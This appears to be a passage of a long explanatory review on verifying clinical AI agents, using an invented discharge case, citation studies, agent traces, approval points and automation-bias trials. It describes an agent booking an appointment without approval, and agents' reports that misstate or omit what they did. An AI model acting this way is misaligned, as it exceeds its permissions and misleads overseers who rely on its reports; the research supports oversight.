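A claim that links to a 100-page guideline is hard to check, even when the guideline supports it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 14 models to attach an exact quotation to every claim. The models received the relevant sections of four American guidelines, on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and answered 222 questions based on the guidelines. An AI judge, which agreed well with two human checkers, decided whether each quotation supported the whole claim.

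| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by the quotation | Claims fully supported after a search of the sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the unsupported details were additions. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the reason, but not the starting week. The larger models had usually read the missing evidence but not quoted it, so their claims were better supported than they appeared, but a nurse who has only the quotation can't tell that. Explicitly telling the models that quotations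 must support every point improved the results for most of them, so a hospital could ask its vendor to try the same.

A source may also be too weak to support the claim. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, call this "citation laundering". In one of their examples, an answer cites a trial in children with prolonged seizures for a statement about patients in general. In another, an answer says that a drug causes a side effect, but the cited study shows only that the two occur together. These errors are easy to miss because the paper is real and concerns the right drug or disease.

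A second model can check the citations, but it may miss overstated claims. Wang and colleagues gave four models 198 pairs of claims, each with a justified claim and a slightly overstated version citing the same source. With ordinary instructions, the models failed to prefer the justified claim in 47.2% of comparisons. Telling them to consider how strong a claim the source warranted reduced this to 24.5%. The pairs were deliberately difficult, so the rates do not show how often checkers fail in routine use, but they are high enough that a hospital should have clinicians check a sample too.

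Developers can also train models to cite better. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians checked 300 cited claims from two versions of a medical agent. They found that 29.9% of the claims were unsupported in the version trained only on outcomes, compared with 5.2% in the version whose training also covered its citations. The sample was deliberately weighted toward doubtful claims, so the difference between the versions is more informative than either rate.

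### Sources that do not fit the patient

A cited passage can match the agent's claim exactly and still be wrong for Mrs. K. It might come from a guideline that the cardiologists replaced last spring, or apply only to patients with healthy kidneys.

Bergamaschi and colleagues tested this with different editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. They gave seven Gemini models cases whose recommended care had recently changed. The up-to-date article raised the share of plans that matched current advice by 15 percentage points on average, while the superseded one left every model scoring lower than it did with no article. Articles for the wrong region had the same effect. Without any article, the models scored 11 points lower on international versions of a case than on American ones. Some of their plans mentioned British ambulance numbers and hospital pathways but used American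 thresholds for diagnosis or treatment, which would make the mistake harder for a British doctor to spot.

Even with the correct article, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced plans that departed from recommended practice in 7.6% of cases when it had the full text, and in 3.8% when it had only the relevant extract. A full article covers many kinds of patient, and the model sometimes followed advice meant for another group or ignored a numerical cut-off. An AI grader scored the plans, though it gave the same score as physicians on 89% of a sample.

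Clinicians are well placed to catch this kind of error because they know the patient and may have information the model lacks. They need to see the guideline's date, its region and the patients it covers, which a bare link does not show. They also need separate links to Mrs. K's chart, because a guideline passage can support the rule that stable patients may go home but cannot show that she is stable.

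### What 46 physicians did with citations

Chanda and colleagues tested how 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, use citations when they make decisions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. For each question, the physician answered alone, saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed the original choice. The researchers did not reveal in the invitation that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

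The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The published counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so it would have done better alone than the physicians did even after they improved.

The physicians judged 60.6% of the cited sources supportive, and about 80% of questions had at least one such source. CORA answered 92.9% of those questions correctly, compared with 65.8% of the others, so it was reasonable for a physician to give less weight to an answer without a supportive source.

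The trouble came when a wrong answer seemed to have support. Overall, physicians adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only CORA was right (RAIR) and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where only they were right (RSR). Those similar averages conceal a large difference:

| Situation | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
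| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought they saw support for the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues attribute these errors to passages that discuss the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that would settle the question. They also argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. That is probably right for most exam questions, but on a ward an outdated guideline can fully support an answer that is no longer correct.

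The study cannot show that apparent support caused physicians to give in, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign citations to look supportive or unsupportive. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage generously. The groups were also small. One different decision among the 23 would move the 34.8% by more than four percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The interval for the 92%, based on 25 decisions, runs from 79% to 100%. The gap is wide enough to take seriously, but the estimates are too imprecise to predict how often physicians would give in elsewhere.

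The study also doesn't show that the citations caused the overall improvement. Nobody saw CORA's answer without citations, and some physicians might have corrected themselves just by looking at the question again. Physicians were also encouraged to read carefully, because they had to rate every source and the software highlighted the relevant sentences, whereas a doctor on a ward round could accept the answer without opening the link.

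Better links to sources may help. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes software that splits an answer into single claims and links each to its own guideline passage. It cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted such answers much more than answers with traditional explanations. Single claims should be easier to check, but the CORA results suggest that extra trust could also make a wrong answer harder to resist, so researchers need to measure more than trust.

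### Justification and cause

Even a perfect citation does not show why the agent made its recommendation. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, give the example of a model that learned about a drug interaction in training, writes its answer from memory, and adds a link to a document that happens to confirm it. The document justifies the answer, but the model would have given the same answer without it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, named this "post-rationalization" and found signs of it in up to 57% of citations.

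Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that adding a few words to a document can change which source a model cites. Their model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

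Between 9% and 15% of citations moved in this way in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% did in a fourth set based on web pages. Three search agents that developers had trained by rewarding correct answers did no better than the model they came from. These results show that a model can choose a citation by matching words. They do not show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, because all four models were small and the researchers had planted the misleading words.

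Van Dort and Heuss found something similar inside another small model. They asked it short factual questions, such as the capital of Uganda, and gave it either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs to see what made it add a citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, and much less on the model's internal representation of the answer. The citation could therefore come from a process parallel to the one that produced the answer.

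For a single decision, this may not matter much. If the passage is current, supports the claim and fits Mrs. K., the physician has a good reason to discharge her whatever happened inside the model. Doctors, too, often remember an answer first and look up the reference afterwards.

Whether the cited guideline actually produced the recommendation matters more when a hospital wants to know how the agent will treat the next patient. If the agent recommended discharge because of "home tomorrow?" in a colleague's note, it may also recommend discharge for someone who does not meet the guideline's criteria, and cite a passage that looks close enough.

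Testers can check whether the recommendation depends on the guidelines at all by running an ablation test, in which they hide everything in the library about discharge criteria, not just the cited passage, and run the agent again. If the agent still recommends sending Mrs. K. home, its answer is coming from something else, either what it learned in training or something in her record.

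## Records of what an agent did

A trace is the time-ordered record of what an agent read, which tools it called, and what it wrote and did. It is better evidence of what happened than anything the agent says about itself, because the software around the language model saves each request and result as it occurs, while the model writes the agent's stated reasons. Testers need this record before they can hide the discharge criteria and run the agent again, because it shows which documents the agent opened the first time and what else it had read by then.

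### What a trace holds

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, lists what a record of an agent's work usually contains: instructions, searches, retrieved documents, calls to other software and their results, memory, intermediate conclusions, messages between agents, and actions. For clinical use, Dinc and Ardic would add the options the agent rejected, the points at which a person reviewed its work, and the reasons staff gave for departing from its advice. The record also needs the time of each step and the version of each model, because a vendor may replace a model, and a later rerun would then test a different one.

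The invented trace below covers the morning of Mrs. K.'s fifth day in hospital. On day 3 she started spironolactone, a heart failure tablet that can raise potassium, and high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm.

| Step | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 06:30:00 | Scheduled run starts with the goal "find patients who could go home"; language model version 4.1 |
| 2 | 06:30:04 | Agent requests notes, tablets and vital signs; receives "weight and oxygen stable for 48 hours, spironolactone since day 3" |
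| 3 | 06:30:09 | Agent requests latest potassium; receives 4.3 mmol/L, sample from day 3, 07:10 |
| 4 | 06:30:12 | Agent calls readmission-risk model, version 2; receives 12% |
| 5 | 06:30:15 | Agent searches guideline library; receives a passage that requires normal potassium before discharge |
| 6 | 06:30:21 | Language model writes "Stable, potassium normal, low risk, criteria met" |
| 7 | 06:30:24 | Agent recommends discharge today on current tablets |
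| 8 | 06:30:31 | Agent books cardiology appointment without approval |
| 9 | 09:13:40 | Physician approves discharge |

The error began at step 3, when the agent queried a copy of the laboratory data that had last updated at noon. The copy was missing the previous evening's potassium result of 5.7, which was above the usual upper limit of about 5. The agent instead got 4.3, a genuine result from before the first tablet. By step 6 it had shortened this to "potassium normal", with no date, and it relied on that for its recommendation at step 7.

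The 5.7 does not appear in the trace because the agent never read it. A careful reader could notice that the sample at step 3 was two days old, but would have to open the laboratory system to find the newer sample.

### From a list of steps to a graph

A list of steps gives the order of events, which readers can easily mistake for cause. The 12% risk estimate came before the recommendation to discharge, but the agent might have made the same recommendation at 30%. Wang and colleagues therefore describe turning the trace into a provenance graph, in which labelled lines connect items and events. To check the agent's grounds, a reader can hide everything except the lines between claims and evidence. Those lines connect "stable" to the weight and oxygen readings, "low risk" to the 12%, "criteria met" to the guideline passage, and "potassium normal" to a sample from day 3.

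The survey defines nine kinds of link. Four are enough to explain Mrs. K.'s case, and a hospital would have to establish them in different ways.

| Link | How a hospital can establish it |
|---|---|
| The request at step 3 produced the 4.3 | The software recorded it |
| The 5.7 invalidates the 4.3 | A person or program compares the results and their dates |
| The 4.3 supports "potassium normal" | A person or a second model judges whether the evidence is good enough |
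| The recommendation depended on the 4.3 | Testers change the result and rerun the agent |

Only the link in the top row comes straight from the log. The third link should be rejected, because a sample taken before the first tablet cannot show that potassium is normal now. Wang and colleagues treat such links as the weakest kind of evidence when the agent itself supplies them by citing a source. They are also cautious about text like that at step 6, since written reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

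To establish the last link, testers could rerun steps 4 to 7 ten times each with a potassium of 4.3 and 5.7, to allow for chance. If the agent recommended discharge every time with the old result and only once with the new one, the old result had clearly mattered. Wang and colleagues point out that more detailed logging can never establish this kind of link, even if a vendor offers to log every word the model writes. They recommend recording each step and spending the rest of the budget on the means to rerun the agent and on people who can judge the evidence.

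*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) suggests similar tests for the clinical agent Decision2Care. Testers can write down in advance how a particular finding should lead to a decision, then see what the agent does. If no guideline specifies the decisive findings, they can remove results from the chart and see whether the decision changes, which is called an ablation test.

### One trace, three readers

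Nobody on a ward round will read nine log entries per patient. The physician needs one line:

"Discharge suggested: weight and oxygen stable for 48 hours, readmission risk 12%, potassium 4.3 (sample two days old)."

The words in brackets are the ones that might have stopped the discharge.

An incident reviewer has more time and needs the order of events. Suppose a ward pharmacist noticed the 5.7 before Mrs. K. left. The reviewer's timeline might look like this:

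| When | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3, 07:10 | Nurse takes blood; potassium is 4.3 | Laboratory system |
| Day 3, 10:00 | Mrs. K. takes her first spironolactone tablet | Medication chart |
| Day 4, 12:00 | Agent's copy of the laboratory data updates for the last time | IT department's log |
| Day 4, 19:20 | Laboratory reports potassium of 5.7 | Laboratory system |
| Day 5, 06:30 | Agent reads 4.3 and recommends discharge | Trace, steps 3 and 7 |
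| Day 5, 09:13 | Physician approves | Trace, step 9 |
| Day 5, 11:40 | Pharmacist sees the 5.7 and physician cancels the discharge | Patient record |
| Day 5, 11:55 | Nurse moves the cardiology appointment | Booking system |

Only two of the eight rows come from the trace, so a reviewer who had only the trace would miss most of what happened. The timeline also shows that nobody acted on the 5.7 for 16 hours, a delay that needs explaining but has nothing to do with the agent.

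An executive needs totals, here for one invented month across all wards:

| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Discharge recommendations | 240 |
| Refused by the physician | 36 (15%) |
| Refused because a result was out of date | 9 of the 36 |
| Accepted and later reversed | 5 |
| Appointments booked | 190 |
| Appointments that staff had to correct | 22 |

Mrs. K. is one of the five reversals. The nine refusals over old results might lead somebody to the faulty data copy. No single physician would see enough cases to suspect it. The 15% is harder to interpret. If it fell to 5%, the agent might have improved, or the physicians might have stopped checking. To tell the difference, the hospital would have to pay someone to review a sample of the accepted recommendations.

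All three views rely on the date of the blood sample. If the software had saved "potassium 4.3" without that date, the physician's line would have looked reassuring, and the reviewer would have had trouble explaining the error.

### Summaries that the agent writes itself

A hospital can produce the physician's line by having software fill in a template from the recorded values, or by asking the language model for a summary. The model's version will probably read better, but it may leave out important information.

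*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with the logs of 5,851 sessions with software developers. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. When another model inferred from a report alone which types of action the agent had taken and how often, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Reports were no more or less detailed in sessions that later needed human correction, so developers could not use the level of detail as a warning.

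Reports can leave out some actions without harm. The sessions averaged about 65 actions, many as routine as opening a file, and nobody wants to read them all. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan. In Mrs. K.'s case, the agent might plan to check today's potassium, find only an old result, and still report "potassium checked".

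The study doesn't show how often such reports are false. The researchers had a model judge whether the logs supported 99 sampled claims by the agents. It accepted 66, but a person reading the same logs accepted 36, so the researchers drew no conclusion from that measure. Clinical agents may also report differently from coding agents. Even so, a template that always prints the value and its date seems the safer choice for a discharge.

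### Long traces and the errors people miss

Giving staff the whole trace avoids omissions, but people overlook errors in long traces. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In one task, the agent calculated how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

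The researchers then tried shorter displays of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable, which fits the flowchart's poor result. Mrs. K.'s trace would also look reasonable, since a sensible doctor might take each of its steps.

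The third study tested a display that combined the checklist with the full trace. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a better-looking trace may not help hospital staff check an agent's work more accurately.

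Better displays help people who already know what they are looking for. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about agents' runs in 38% less time with a purpose-built display, taking 90 seconds per question instead of 145. Such a display would suit an incident reviewer looking for the potassium result, but a physician with no reason to suspect the potassium would first have to realize that it needed checking.

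### The few tests on clinicians

Few studies seem to have tested trace displays on clinicians, and none appears to have tested them on hospital managers. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three American physicians reviewed 315 exam-style cases with images. They compared the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model with and without access to literature search, image analysis and calculators.

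The physicians preferred the tool-using trace in 84% of cases, most often because it cited guidelines or studies. They rejected it in 50 cases. In 21 of those, the agent had repeated itself without making progress and produced a long, disjointed trace.

The physicians also ranked the final answers of both versions and of an older model by how willing they would be to adopt them. The tool-using version was right in only 34.9% of cases, and the physicians ranked it first in 49 of the 205 cases it got wrong (23.9%). Yan and colleagues call this over-reliance. That label may be too strong, because the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if they would not have acted on any of them.

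A larger limitation is that the study varied the agent but not the display. No physician saw the same answer with and without its trace, so the results show that these three physicians liked evidence of tool use but don't show whether it helped them catch mistakes. Yan and colleagues say they chose an older model because newer ones hid the details of tool use from users. Before signing a contract, a hospital should find out whether it will receive the full trace.

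*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) came closer to a realistic review. Clinicians reviewed 50 diagnostic traces, balanced between correct and incorrect diagnoses. For each step, they saw what the agent had observed, written and done, along with an automated checker's confidence in that step. A study of discharge decisions could use the same design, with a comparison group that sees only the recommendation.

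### Scoring the reasoning automatically

If people can't read every trace, a program could score them all and pass the worst to a reviewer. Zhu, Tang and colleagues built such a scorer in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (September 2026). One language model answered questions from three medical datasets by writing trajectories, which are chains of reasoning from a patient's findings to a conclusion. Another graded the trajectories on coherence, evidence support, completeness, traceability (whether the conclusion follows from the steps) and hallucination (the share of assertions that are fabricated or unsupported).

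The overall score also includes the quality of individual steps and whether the conclusion matches the known answer. It is calculated from a weighted average of the six merits and a weighted average of two faults:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (merits − faults)))

The fault score weights hallucination at 60% and invalid steps at 40%. Suppose a trajectory scores 0.8 on every merit, 0.5 on hallucination because half of its assertions are unsupported, and 0.3 on invalid steps. Its fault score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. Subtracting this from 0.8 leaves 0.38, and the final score is 0.98 out of 1. A fluent argument can therefore score almost perfectly when half of its assertions are unsupported.

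The published results also show that a high total score can hide a poor hallucination grade. About 12% of the trajectories formed a group that Zhu and colleagues call "coherent but wrong". This group's total score averaged 0.94, against 0.999 for the good trajectories, but its hallucination grade was far worse (0.43 against 0.03). A hospital using such a scorer should check the separate grades as well as the total.

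To see which errors the scorer detects, the researchers deliberately damaged good trajectories. Inserting irrelevant steps or substituting reasoning from another question lowered the score by 27% to 51%. Multiplying numbers by a factor between 2 and 10, or deleting key steps, lowered it by only 4% to 7%. Since the score barely drops when a number is several times too high, the scorer is unlikely to detect a real potassium result that is two days out of date.

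The scores were more useful for improving a model's answers. The researchers showed a small model five examples of good and bad reasoning with their scores. Its accuracy at judging how ill elderly patients were rose from 39.0% to 73.8%, and its hallucination grade fell from 0.189 to 0.025. On open-ended clinical questions, accuracy rose only from 22.9% to 24.6%.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest a practical limit of four steps, because hallucination rose from 0.11 at step four to 0.39 in chains longer than six steps. But they had asked for two to five steps, so they may have added faulty steps to many of the longest chains themselves.

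Three geriatricians then rated 300 trajectories without seeing the scores. Two of them agreed moderately with the scorer's ranking (correlations of 0.30 to 0.49 on most qualities), and the third agreed less. Agreement was lower on hallucination, the fault ward staff would most want to catch. In the one case published in detail, a 95-year-old man with chest pain, the doctors gave the trajectory the scorer ranked lowest 3.33 out of 5 and the one it ranked in the middle 2.67.

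The scorer has so far graded answers to written questions, not logs from a hospital agent. Part of its score also depends on knowing the right answer, which ward staff would not have at 06:30.

### Memory, several agents and logs that can change

Mrs. K.'s trace covers a single run, but many agents save notes for the next one. If the agent stored "potassium normal" in its memory, it could read that tomorrow as an established fact, and tomorrow's trace would contain no blood result. Wang and colleagues recommend attaching a source, a time and a history of changes to every stored item. None of the memory systems they reviewed fully handled conflicts between old and new information.

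Responsibility becomes harder to assign when several agents share the work. Suppose one vendor's agent summarises the record and another vendor's agent recommends discharge. The log can show that the first agent passed on "potassium normal" without a date, but not whether the second would have decided differently with the date. Some research systems test this by replaying a run with one agent's message changed. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* reports an American Medical Association proposal to share responsibility among the developer, the hospital and the clinician. Two vendors would have to divide the developer's share, and each could blame the other unless someone replayed the run with the date included.

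Another weakness is that whoever operates the agent can usually edit, shorten or reorder its log. This hardly matters when engineers are debugging their own product, but it is a serious problem if Mrs. K.'s family complains and the vendor holds the only copy of step 3. The problem remains even where the law requires someone to keep logs.

Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. One common method gives each entry a short code calculated from its own content and the previous entry's code. If someone changed "day 3" to "day 5" at step 3, the codes from that entry onward would no longer match. The hospital needs to keep a copy of the latest code where the vendor cannot reach it, because otherwise the vendor could change an entry and recalculate the codes to match.

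In June 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that the descriptions of the systems they reviewed established no guarantee that tampering with records would be detectable. They also warned that a protected log can still contain bad judgements, and that removing private details to protect patients may remove what an auditor needs to check.

Among 25 catalogue entries, the survey found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results through memory and intermediate claims to actions and repairs. The survey built its collection by following citations from 15 starting works, so it may have missed such a benchmark. For now, buyers have no standard score for comparing vendors' traces. They could run a small test by planting an outdated blood result in a dummy record, letting each vendor's agent process the record, and asking a nurse to find the fault from the trace.

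### Approval points

A trace mostly helps after something has gone wrong. An approval point is an earlier step at which the agent must stop and show the basis for its recommendation, and a person decides whether it may continue. Dinc and Ardic recommend setting an agent's limits by the kind of patient, the actions it may take and the risk of the decision, with fixed stop points that apply whatever the agent recommends. The surrounding software has to enforce them, because the language model may not follow an instruction to stop.

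Stopping for approval at every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and staff would soon approve without reading. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. Stopping at those alone would have interrupted at most about one session in five. The share in a hospital could be very different, but the agent should still stop before anything that is hard to undo. Without approval, it can look up guidelines and book appointments that staff can move.

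The person who approves an agent's actions also needs more choices than yes or no. Decision2Care limits the agent to a predefined set of options and records the evidence available at each stage and the probability the agent gave each option, so that the clinician can approve, modify or reject an order. Its evaluation used past cases, so nobody yet knows how clinicians would use that record. In the first browser study, four of the 12 participants wanted to propose an alternative when the agent stopped for approval. Mrs. K.'s physician, for example, might want to approve only after a repeat potassium test.

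At step 7, a good approval screen would show the proposed discharge, each reason for it with its date, and the appointment that depends on the decision. It would also show the agent's assumption that potassium had not changed since day 3. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants valued seeing assumptions and sometimes used them to find errors, which is a modest reason to include them.

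The physician might still approve without reading any of it. For known dangers, the hospital can add a rule that works even then. For example, if a patient takes spironolactone and the latest potassium result the agent can find is more than 24 hours old, the software blocks the recommendation and requests a new test. This rule would have blocked Mrs. K.'s discharge recommendation at 06:30, before the physician saw it.

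## What explanations do to clinicians' judgement

A rule can block Mrs. K.'s discharge only if somebody foresaw the danger. For every other error, the hospital depends on the physician noticing that the agent is wrong. Many people expect explanations to help physicians notice, and researchers have tested this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

### Heat maps over the wrong part of the X-ray

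The best-known test is a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

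Each clinician then saw six cases with an AI model's ratings. The model was reasonably accurate for three of the cases, but for the other three the researchers had trained it to be biased, for example to rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that the model had used.

| AI model | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
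|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps highlighted features unrelated to pneumonia, such as the low bone density of patients over 80, which should have exposed the model's bias. Yet clinicians who saw them were only 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a benefit from heat maps when a model is biased. But even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

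Jabbour commented that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A physician who sees colour over the ribs must know that colour marks what the model used, realise that bone is irrelevant to pneumonia, suspect that the model is using bone as a sign of age, and then discount its rating. A busy physician could fail at any of these steps. The trial used written cases and only one kind of explanation, so a plain sentence such as "this rating is based mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better.

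### Why most studies report better decisions

The wider literature looks much more favourable to explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust, 24 reported an increase.

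These results conflict with Jabbour's less than they seem to, because only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI output. Two found that explanations did protect them, two found that explanations did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time even when the researchers had chosen cases it got wrong. Both studies that found protection used displays designed to make clinicians compare alternatives, rather than the usual heat map.

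The figure of 23 out of 34 also partly reflects the benefit of the AI itself, because the review accepted comparisons with no AI as well as comparisons with unexplained AI. In one study that the review counted as an improvement, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The prediction therefore accounted for 5.2 of the six percentage points gained, and the heat map for a statistically insignificant 0.8. Of the changes neurosurgeons made to their decisions after seeing the explanation, 31% were for the worse.

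Small samples are another reason for caution. Two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated most of them at high risk of bias.

An explanation can also improve average accuracy while making errors harder to catch. The clearest evidence comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 623 lay people tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, first alone and then with AI, or the other way round. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four displays.

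| What people saw | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

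The displays come in the same order in every column, so the more a display helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. Written explanations, which a language model produced, came out best overall only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects held at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would raise the overall score whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A study that reported only the average would therefore make them look successful for almost any usable AI, even though people had become worse at catching its mistakes.

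In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. The language model's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and the explanation mistakenly matched the mole's abnormal features to such signs, which was plausible but misleading to people without medical training. The written explanations rarely invented signs, but they often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. When the AI was right, people also followed written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor, which suggests that an explanation's quality had little to do with its effect.

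Higher trust does not show that clinicians are catching more errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent review of clinical work with AI, includes 57 studies that measured trust. Most just asked people how much they trusted the system, and only six checked whether trust rose and fell with the system's correctness. Clinicians can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation, as 27 ophthalmologists often did in a study described by Ud Din and colleagues.

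### Training and wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects physicians from being misled by errors in AI advice. Their trial was first released as the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and then published in NEJM AI in 2026. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

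Other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants with sound advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if the whole loss came from those, it was about 28 points on each. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was probably larger among physicians who read the flawed advice.

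The trial does not show that the course was useless, because there was no untrained group to compare with. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. It also doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than no advice, since everyone was offered ChatGPT. And it did not compare advice with and without reasons, so it cannot reveal whether the reasons made the errors more convincing. What it does establish is that a 20-hour course is not enough to let a hospital assume its physicians will catch a model's mistakes. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning signals for physicians with similar training.)

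Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source does this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning by Sánchez (2026), describes an experiment that directly supports their objection. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it to an AI system in some cases and to a human expert in others. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount either way.

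The reply is a good reason not to treat automation bias as a new weakness that appears only with software, but it is less reassuring for a hospital that wants to deploy an agent. A mistaken colleague usually misleads the team about one patient, and over the years the team learns whose opinion to double-check. A faulty agent could give the same kind of wrong advice on every ward at 06:30, worded as confidently as when it is right.

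### Experience helps, up to a point

More experienced radiologists are better at resisting wrong AI suggestions, but even they follow many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

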